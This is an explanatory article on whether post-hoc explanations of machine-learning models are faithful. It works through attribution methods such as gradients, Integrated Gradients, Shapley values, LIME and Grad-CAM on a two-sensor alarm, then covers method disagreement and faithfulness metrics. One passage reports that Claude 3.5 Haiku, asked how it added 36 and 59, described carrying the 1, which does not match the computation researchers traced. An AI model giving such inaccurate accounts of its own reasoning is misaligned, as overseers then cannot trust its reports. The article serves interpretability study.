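# Do post-hoc explanations faithfully track what a model computes?

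## What is a post-hoc explanation, and when is it faithful?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's output, produced without changing the model. People want such accounts because a neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations using numbers set by training, and none of those numbers has a label such as "income" or "tumour". Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, have built many methods for turning this arithmetic into something readable. The result may be a coloured overlay on an X-ray, a list of reasons, a diagram of part of a network or a paragraph of English. Doctors, lenders and engineers read these results as statements about the model, and those statements can be wrong.

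### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model is a function that takes in an application and returns an estimated probability that the applicant will default. The application consists of features, which are separate input quantities such as income, length of credit history or number of late payments. The bank refuses anyone whose probability is above a threshold. United States law requires the bank to give refused applicants the principal reasons. One refused applicant receives a notice listing two, past delinquency and too many recent credit inquiries.

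That notice would clearly be false if the model had no access to delinquency records. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) works through a harder case. It measures the model's output in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment), so a higher number is worse for the applicant. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4, but only when an application has both. The selection procedure, which researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed, splits that joint effect evenly. Credit history and credit use get 2 points each, so a notice limited to two reasons omits both.

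If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, correcting it would take 4 points off the applicant's number, more than correcting either of the reasons on the notice, but the applicant would have no reason to check it. Removing both listed reasons takes off 5.5 points, while removing delinquency and heavy credit use takes off 7. So the notice is accurate as a list of the factors with the largest shares of the total, with joint effects split evenly, but not as a list of the corrections that would help the applicant most.

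Shanklin and colleagues conclude from cases like this that an explanation must make a definite claim before anyone can test its accuracy. A bare list of features doesn't make such a claim until someone specifies what the list is supposed to assert. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the test must be able to refute the explanation, a condition with roots in the philosophy of science. Otherwise, the test would pass almost any explanation.

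### The kinds of explanation

A model's score, written f(x) for an input x, is the number it assigns to the output being explained. In the loan case, the score is the log-odds of default. For an image classifier, it is usually the probability of the predicted class or the logit, the raw number that the network converts into a probability.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. The loan notice is an attribution with only the top two entries kept. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and the numbers form a heat map that researchers call a saliency map.

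Other explanations come from inside the network. One kind is a circuit, a small part of the network proposed to produce a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are components (or the things they represent) and whose edges are the flow of information between them. According to *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a circuit is faithful if the model still performs the behaviour when an experimenter replaces the activity outside the circuit.

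Language models can also write explanations themselves. A self-explanation is a model's statement of why it gave an answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. It is not quite "post-hoc", because it comes first and may help produce the answer. Self-explanations have a milder version of this problem. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking a model to explain itself may alter its decision.

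All of these are post-hoc because they leave the model as it is. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) contrast this with building a model in a restricted form, such as a short list of if-then rules, so that people can read it directly.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of the model it describes, and plausible to the degree that it seems convincing to a person. Both terms were already in use, but the standard source for the distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), in which Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept conflating the two. Their example is a system with an extra component, trained on reasons written by people, that writes out reasons for each decision. This training rewards text that resembles human explanations, whether or not it reflects what the model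 computed.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Anthropic's plain-language companion to the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but it does not describe the computation the researchers found.

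An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022) give the extreme example of a copy of all the model's weights, the numbers set in training. It is perfectly faithful but no use to anyone. They also describe a more ordinary case, in which an attribution for a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative puts most of the importance on "the" and "a". The attribution may be faulty, or the model may really depend on an accidental pattern in how those words appeared in its training data. If the model does depend on it, the explanation is correct, however silly it looks, and the user badly needs to see it.

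Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches what the model computes, and if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answers.

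In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) show that training can push an explanation towards what people expect with little change in the model's behaviour. They pasted items of clothing onto unrelated photographs and added misleading cues, such as a coloured square in the corner that tended to appear with a particular garment. Then they trained image classifiers with an extra penalty for attributions that fell outside the garment. A measure of how much importance the attributions placed on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images where the cue no longer indicated the answer rose by at most 1.6 points on average, and better-looking attributions did not reliably score higher on tests of faithfulness. Changing the training images, for instance by showing the model the garment alone, improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points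 on average. The setting is artificial, and the method is not itself post-hoc because it changes the model during training.

Plausible explanations can still be useful evidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), access to a language model's self-explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we should expect explanations to be only partly right. Explanations lose information because they simplify, so they will disagree with the model on some inputs, and a determined critic will find those inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead for a standard that grades how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks and inputs.

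An explanation can be true of a model's behaviour (how the score responds when the input changes) and false of its mechanism (the steps that produce the score). Carrying the 1 gives the same sums as Claude's two paths whenever both get the answer right, so someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which procedure produced them. Lyu and colleagues make the same point with sorting algorithms, which return identical lists through different steps. Much of the argument about faithfulness is between people who have behaviour in mind and people who have mechanism in mind.

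### True of the model, true of the world

Three claims are easily confused: that the model is accurate, that the explanation is true of the model, and that the explanation is true of the world. Each can hold while another fails. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish the first two as predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction it explains is wrong, and explanations of this kind are the most useful to anyone repairing the model.

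A correct reading of a model can still be misleading about the world, as in a study that Murdoch and colleagues recount. Researchers used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, with a model simple enough to read directly. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was in the records because the hospitals had treated patients with asthma aggressively, and the treatment worked. Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have given these patients low priority when they needed urgent care.

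A model can rely on a feature that has no association with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is associated with high blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. An attribution that marks age as important correctly describes the model's formula, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that age is associated with the disease. Similarly, if the loan applicant follows advice to raise their salary, the model's estimate of default may well fall, but we can't tell from the model's formula whether the real chance of default would fall too.

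An attribution method sometimes describes the world, or at least the data, when the user wanted to know about the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. One attribution method gave body mass index no importance. Another gave it some, because it correlates with features the model does use, such as waist circumference. They then tried both methods on a model of loan defaults, setting each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the method that credits only the features the model uses. That method suits a refused applicant, who wants to know about the bank's model. But when they looked for the genes behind a simulated response to a cancer drug, the method that spreads credit across correlated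 features found more of the right ones, which is what matters to a biologist who does not much care which model was fitted.

### Scope, design and stability

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues described the central difficulty of the field as assessing the "scope and quality" of explanations. Quality is a broad term, so it helps to ask separately about a method's scope, design and stability.

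An explanation's scope is the model, outputs, inputs and questions it is meant to cover. The most common distinction in scope is between local and global explanations. A local explanation covers one input, or that input and its near neighbours, while a global one covers the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, a global attribution gives age a single importance, while a local attribution gives it a different importance for each patient. The loan notice is local, and generalising from it would be a mistake. Heavy credit use lowers this applicant's score by 4 points only because their credit history is short, and it would not lower the score of someone with the same credit use and a long history.

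Design covers the choices built into the method. Many attribution methods need a baseline, an input that stands for a feature being absent. In the loan procedure, the baseline is a reference applicant whom the bank would approve. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one who only just qualifies, because the notice is meant to show where the application fell short. The choice of baseline can change the reasons on the notice. For example, if a rejected applicant has the same income as the one who only just qualifies, but well below the 75th percentile, the notice may list income under the strong baseline and will not list it under the borderline one.

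Explanation methods also differ in how much of the model they use. Black-box methods need only inputs and outputs. They change a feature, run the model again, and record how the score changes. White-box methods also use the model's internals. Some follow the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature, back through the network's layers. Circuits require access to the activity inside the network. A black-box method can't distinguish between two models with identical outputs, however differently they work, so it can be used to study a model's behaviour but not its mechanism.

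Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under a stated change, such as a small change of input, a new random seed or retraining. Murdoch and colleagues treat it as a precondition for trust. The loan case suggests why, since two applicants with nearly identical files and scores who receive unrelated reasons may doubt that those reasons describe how the model scored them. But whether stability is desirable depends on what is changed. Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular saliency methods produce much the same picture after the experimenter replaces the model's weights with random ones. Those explanations are very stable, but a developer could not use them to find a fault in the weights.

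## What does each attribution method claim about the model?

A feature attribution divides one score among many features, and the model alone does not determine how to divide it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the task to solving a single equation that has infinitely many solutions because each feature is a separate unknown. Researchers impose extra conditions to get one answer, and those conditions determine what the numbers mean.

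A very small model shows how much depends on them. An alarm has two sensors, each reading 1 if it has fired and 0 if it has not, and it sounds if either one fires. Its score is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

which is 1 when the alarm sounds and 0 when it is silent. Suppose both sensors have fired, so the input is x = (1, 1), and take as the baseline x′ = (0, 0), where neither has. Nothing about this model is hidden, yet standard methods give the two sensors (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or values in between.

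### The gradient and occlusion

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the slope of the score as feature i changes and the others stay the same. One backward pass through a neural network computes it for every feature.

At (1, 1) the readings add up to 2. Lowering either of them slightly leaves the total well above 1, so the score does not move and the attribution is (0, 0). This attribution is correct for tiny changes but a poor guide to large ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a smoother example, the function 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs from 0 to about 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only about 0.034 at x = 1. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the feature has already had nearly all the effect it can have.

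The plain gradient needs no baseline, but the user still has to decide whether to keep its sign or only its size, and whether to multiply each slope by the feature's value, which is called gradient × input. Because the slope of a deep network can fluctuate sharply from one point to the next, another option, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. The user has to choose how much noise to add. If we let the alarm's formula accept any numbers as readings, SmoothGrad's score for each sensor is the probability that the noise brings the total below 1, which is about 0.08 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 0.24 when it is 1.

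Occlusion makes a large change instead of a tiny one. The attribution is the drop in the score when feature i takes its baseline value:

f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced).

For the first sensor this is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the second sensor also gets 0. Both numbers are again correct, because the alarm would still have sounded with only one of the sensors. But they don't imply that the sensors have nothing to do with the alarm.

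Occlusion results also depend on how much the user removes at once. Covering both sensors together gives a drop of 1, while covering only one does not silence the alarm. With photographs, users usually slide a patch across the image and choose its size and filling (such as black, grey or a blur). A small patch may miss evidence that appears in two places because it covers only one of them at a time.

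### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published Integrated Gradients in 2017. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slope along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the alarm example, both readings rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate. In the first half of the path, their total is below 1 and each sensor's slope is 1. After the halfway point, the alarm is sounding and both slopes are 0. Each sensor's average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the reading's change of 1 gives the attribution (0.5, 0.5).

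These numbers add up to 1, the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Integrated Gradients has this property, called completeness, whenever the score has a well-behaved slope along the line. At each point on the line, multiplying each feature's slope by the distance that feature travels and adding the results gives the rate at which the score is changing. The integral of that rate is the total change. Software approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 steps.

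So the method divides up a difference from a baseline, and the division depends on which baseline is used. If the baseline is (1, 0), with the first sensor already firing, the score is 1 along the whole line and both sensors get 0. Sarpong and Commey work through the case of a device that needs both signals, f = x₁x₂. The baseline (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), while (1, 0) gives the second signal all the credit, because only that signal changes. With photographs, a black baseline always gives black pixels an importance of zero, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the model recognises a crow by its blackness.

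The straight line is also a choice. Suppose the path on the alarm first raises sensor 1 to its full reading and then raises sensor 2. Sensor 1 now gets 1 and sensor 2 gets 0. The total is still 1, so completeness is no basis for choosing between the paths. The usual argument for the straight line is that it treats interchangeable features alike. But it passes through inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), which on/off sensors never produce and where a trained network may behave erratically.

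A related method, DeepLIFT, needs only one backward pass. It compares each network unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) says this lets information propagate "even when the gradient is zero". For the alarm, the total of the readings rises by 2 and the score rises by 1, so DeepLIFT assigns half a point to each increase of 1 in a reading, and the result is again (0.5, 0.5).

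### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to share a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply it to a model, treat the features as players and define v(S) as the score when only the features in the set S are present. Then add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the score rises when feature i arrives. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of those rises:

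φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where d is the number of features and |S| is the number in the set. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The alarm's two sensors can be added in two orders. In either order, the first sensor raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each sensor comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is 0.5. Occlusion measures only the contribution of the sensor added last, so it gives each sensor 0.

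Shapley proved that this is the only rule satisfying four conditions: the values add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each. People often cite the theorem as a reason to prefer these explanations, but it takes v as given, and a machine-learning model does not come with a definition of v. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so whoever defines v has to decide what to put in its place.

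There are two main ways to fill in the missing features. The marginal version uses values from a baseline or from other records, regardless of the remaining features' values. The conditional version uses only values that tend to occur alongside the features that are present. Suppose a different alarm reads only sensor 1, in a building where the two sensors always agree. The marginal version gives sensor 2 no credit, while the conditional version gives it half, because sensor 2's reading tells you what the alarm will do. This is why one of Chen and colleagues' methods gave importance to body mass index, which the model did not use.

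Sarpong and Commey report that experts disagree about whether to use the marginal or conditional version of Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for nearly all purposes, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, object that the marginal version tests the model on combinations that never occur in the data. For example, if two sensors always agree, a calculation that uses f(1, 0) relies on a case nobody has seen. Sarpong and Commey endorse neither version, but recommend that anyone reporting Shapley values name the one they used.

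SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, is a family of methods for computing or approximating these values. An exact calculation needs the score for all 2^d subsets of d features, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP samples subsets instead and works with any model. TreeSHAP computes exact values for models made of decision trees by using the trees' structure.

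### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a simple imitation of the model around one input. It switches features on and off at random, runs the model on each altered input, and gives more weight to those that are closer to the original. Then it fits a simple function g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

Each z is an altered input, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple. The coefficients of g are the attribution.

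The alarm has only four on/off inputs, so there is no need to sample, and a function with three numbers needs no penalty. Let g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. Give the original input (1, 1) a weight of 1, and multiply by a, a number between 0 and 1, for each sensor switched off. The task is then to minimise

(1 − b − w₁ − w₂)² + a(1 − b − w₁)² + a(1 − b − w₂)² + a²b².

The solution is w₁ = w₂ = a/(1 + a), with b = 1/(1 + a)². If a is close to 0, the fit depends almost entirely on the original input and its nearest neighbours. The alarm sounds for all of these, so a constant imitates it best there, and both sensors get about 0. If a is 0.5, each sensor gets a third. If a is 1, all four inputs count equally and each sensor gets 0.5.

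So LIME can agree with the gradient or with Shapley values on this model, depending on the width of the neighbourhood. Each fit is the best available for its own weights. The number a is a setting in the software, so even a user who leaves it at the default has chosen a neighbourhood.

LIME has other settings too. For a photograph, someone has to decide how to cut the image into superpixels, the patches that LIME switches on and off. For numerical data, the default software sorts values into bins before fitting, as Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. With many features, LIME has to sample, so repeated runs can differ.

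KernelSHAP is the same kind of regression, but its weights are fixed, so there is no kernel width to choose. It gives infinite weight to the original input and the baseline, so g must match the model exactly at both. For the alarm, this forces b = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 1. The two remaining inputs affect w₁ and w₂ equally, so the result is (0.5, 0.5).

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains image classifiers built from convolutional layers. Such a layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, each recording where in the image some pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, averages it over all positions in the grid, and uses that average as the channel's weight:

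map = ReLU( Σ αₖAₖ ), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over positions.

Aₖ is the k-th channel, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. Software then stretches the coarse map over the photograph. The result indicates which regions of a chosen layer support the class. It does not divide the score among pixels, and completeness does not generally hold.

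The user's main choice is the layer. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) gives the usual reason for choosing the last convolutional layer: it offers the best compromise between semantic content and spatial detail.

To apply Grad-CAM to the alarm, we can treat its sensors as an image two pixels wide. At the pixels, the gradient is zero and so is the map. Now suppose we apply Grad-CAM at a later layer that has shrunk the image to one cell. One network might compute the alarm as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Its single channel has the value 0 at our input, so the map is 0. Another might compute it as (x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its two channels have the values 2 and 1 and the weights 1 and −1, so the map is 1. The maps differ even though the two networks give the same output for every input. This is a defect for someone studying the model's behaviour, but it might be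 informative about the mechanism, provided the reader remembers that the map describes one layer.

### Fitting simple functions in different places

LIME explicitly fits a simple function to a complicated one. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP do too. Each method's attributions are the coefficients of the linear function that best fits the model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, which is the set of inputs on which the function has to fit, and in the loss, which measures how bad the fit is. Depending on the method, the loss compares either the function's values or its slopes with the model's.

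| Method | Neighbourhood | What has to match | Each sensor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input with vanishingly small noise | Slopes | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | The input with noise of a chosen size | Slopes | 0 to 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | The line from the baseline to the input | Slopes | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | The input with one feature removed | Drop in score | 0 |
| LIME | The input with random features removed, weighted by closeness | Score | 0 to 0.5 |
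| KernelSHAP | The input with random features removed, with Shapley's weights | Score | 0.5 |

Agarwal and colleagues had already found one such link. If LIME adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of switching them off, and drops its distance weights and penalty, then with enough samples it converges to the same attributions as SmoothGrad. Both methods then describe the model's behaviour in the same neighbourhood of the input, even though only SmoothGrad uses gradients.

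Small details of the fit can matter as much as the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues' linear functions have no constant term b. Removing b from the LIME fit above changes each sensor's share from a/(1 + a), which lies between 0 and 0.5, to (1 + a)/(2 + a), which lies between 0.5 and 0.67. Han and colleagues' account also does not cover Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this. If an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the best simple function's worst error over all inputs. For the alarm, LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood gives the constant 1, which is exactly right whenever a sensor has fired and completely wrong when neither has. Weighting all four inputs equally gives 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, which is wrong by 0.25 on every input, and no linear function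 has a smaller worst error. Looking for the best explanation of a nonlinear model is therefore meaningless without first naming the inputs the explanation should cover. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further, arguing that we learn nothing new about a model from common explanations unless we can assume something about how simple or stable the model is.

Han and colleagues propose that, when choosing a method, people should at minimum require it to recover the model if the model is linear. For example, if f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 10), the gradient gives (3, 1), the model's coefficients. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (3, 10), the coefficients multiplied by the inputs. They therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad and the Gaussian version of LIME for continuous features, along with versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient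 × input that omit the multiplication by the input. For binary features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion.

The rule only partly settles which explanation to use. Someone who wants to know how sensitive the model is to each feature should indeed prefer (3, 1). But someone who wants to know where the score of 13 came from should prefer (3, 10), which makes the second feature the most important instead of the first. For the alarm, whose sensors are either on or off, the rule excludes the gradient but still allows occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP, whose answers range from 0 to 0.5. Han and colleagues accept that, within each type of data, users must choose the neighbourhood that suits their purpose.

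Their experiments suggest that the results of testing explanations also depend on how the test alters the features. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, this should change the prediction very little. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

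In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey show that newer methods still depend on these choices. They sort the field by five of them: what a missing feature means, what the baseline is, which path to follow, which altered inputs to use, and what quantity to pass back through the layers in methods such as DeepLIFT. Many later variants change one of these. For example, Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, and Guided Integrated Gradients adapts the path to the model. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

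### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often these differences trouble people who use the methods at work. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, all regular users of such tools. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often met some form of disagreement. Twenty-four thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are different quantities. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

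Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k that the two have in common.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

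The other two measures apply to any features the user cares about. Rank correlation compares the two orderings as a whole, and pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Suppose one explanation of a refused loan ranks delinquency, inquiries and short credit history highest, in that order, and another ranks inquiries, delinquency and income highest, all counting against the applicant. Feature agreement and sign agreement are both two-thirds, but rank agreement is zero.

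They then compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) on models for tables, text and images. One model was a neural network that used seven features to predict the risk scores that COMPAS, a commercial system, had given criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom of the other's ranking. On a classifier of news stories, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when both scored the same superpixels, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

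On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Han and colleagues' theory predicts this division between methods that report a model's sensitivities and methods that multiply those sensitivities by the inputs. At least some of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey generalize this point, arguing that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same baseline, path and other choices.

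Few practitioners seem to resolve conflicts between explanations by first deciding what they want to know. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Participants saw at least some disagreement in 96% of cases. This doesn't estimate how common conflict is, because the researchers picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement. When asked which explanation they would rely on, people often gave different answers for the same pair, but they favoured KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the conflicts that involved it. Of 14 respondents who described how they handle conflicts in their own work, 12 used a rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do. These samples are small.

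Another response is to train models so that explanation methods disagree less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains for agreement between methods alongside accuracy, and lets developers control how much disagreement remains. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that they have understood the model. In the alarm example, the gradient and occlusion both assign 0 to each sensor, yet switching both sensors off silences the alarm.

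## How is faithfulness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Most tests of a feature attribution alter the input and record how the model's score changes. If an attribution correctly identifies the features that matter, removing them should lower the score, and keeping only them should preserve it. Researchers have turned this idea into many measures, which often rank different attribution methods first. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

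### The main measures

Two of the best-known measures are the ones that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues proposed in *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages supporting the right answer. Comparing an explanation with those passages tests only its plausibility, because the model may have relied on other words. So DeYoung and colleagues also ran the model again on altered texts. Let R be the set of features that an explanation picks out as important, and let f(x) be the probability of the class the model predicted. Then

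comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the features in R, and low sufficiency, because those features are enough to support the prediction. An attribution scores every feature instead of selecting a set, so the tester takes the highest-scoring features, often at several cut-offs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which examines language models with some layers removed, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads).

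In the two-sensor alarm, f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), both sensors have fired, and a sensor reading 0 counts as absent. If an explanation names only sensor 1, its comprehensiveness is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0, the worst possible result for this model, while its sufficiency is f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 0, which is perfect. Both numbers are correct because sensor 1 was enough to set off the alarm but was not necessary. For a device that needs both signals, the results are reversed: naming one signal gives the best comprehensiveness, 1, and the worst sufficiency, also 1. Naming both of the alarm's sensors gives perfect scores on both measures, but a list of every feature has a sufficiency of 0 for any model, so it is only fair to compare lists of the same length.

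Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ignore the sizes of the attributions once the tester has chosen the top features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced a measure that uses them. It treats an attribution φ as a forecast: if the input changes from x to x − I, the score should fall by φ·I, the sum of each feature's attribution times its change. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast,

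infidelity = average over I of [ φ·I − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²,

and lower is better. The tester decides which changes I to include, and for the alarm this decides which attribution wins.

| Changes included in the test | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Either sensor lowered slightly | (0, 0) |
| Either sensor switched off alone | (0, 0) |
| Both sensors switched off together | Any pair that adds up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.5) or (1, 0) |
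| Sensor 1 off, sensor 2 off and both off, equally often | (0.33, 0.33) |
| Both off nearly always, one off occasionally | Close to (0.5, 0.5) |

Yeh and colleagues proved general versions of several of these results. The gradient has the lowest infidelity when the test makes vanishingly small changes to single features. Occlusion has the lowest when the test removes one feature at a time, and Shapley values do when it removes sets of features with Shapley's weights. If the test always removes every feature at once, all attributions with completeness tie. The choice among these distributions of changes therefore determines which methods score best, whatever the model. Yeh and colleagues proposed designing new attributions by choosing more sensible changes. For photographs, they suggested removing square patches, because the neighbours of a single missing pixel reveal most of what it showed.

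With images, researchers most often use the deletion and insertion curves. For deletion, the tester ranks the pixels by attribution, replaces the top-ranked ones with a baseline value, records the score, and continues down the ranking until the whole image has gone. For insertion, the tester starts with an image made entirely of baseline values and restores the original pixels, again from the top of the ranking. With d features, the two results are

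deletion = (1/d) × Σᵢ f(x with the top i features replaced)

insertion = (1/d) × Σᵢ f(x with only the top i features kept),

where i runs from 1 to d. A good ranking makes the score collapse early in deletion and recover early in insertion, so low deletion and high insertion are better. In practice, testers move many pixels at each step.

The deletion and insertion curves depend only on the order of the features. In the alarm example, the deletion scores are 1 and then 0, averaging 0.5, and the insertion scores are 1 and 1, whichever sensor goes first. The attributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) therefore get the same scores, even though the first gives sensor 1 nine times as much credit as sensor 2 and the second does the reverse.

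### Removal creates unfamiliar inputs

Tests that remove pixels, like the occlusion method, have to replace them with black, grey, a blur or noise. The resulting image is often out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. If the score then falls, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be handling an unfamiliar image badly.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain tumour detection model that classifies a scan correctly. When they black out patches unrelated to the tumour, the model switches to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A removal test would count those patches as evidence of a tumour. Across many scans, the errors also tend towards "healthy", and the model predicts it more often as more patches are blacked out.

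Researchers call this lean missingness bias. They measure it by comparing p(c), the share of intact inputs that the model puts in class c, with p′(c), the share after random removal:

missingness bias = Σ over classes c of p′(c) × log[ p′(c) / p(c) ].

If a model predicts tumours in half of the intact scans but only a tenth of the altered ones, the bias is about 0.37. If the shares do not change, the bias is 0. The measure is crude because some change in the shares may be appropriate. Random removal hides some tumours completely, and "healthy" is a reasonable prediction when no tumour is visible.

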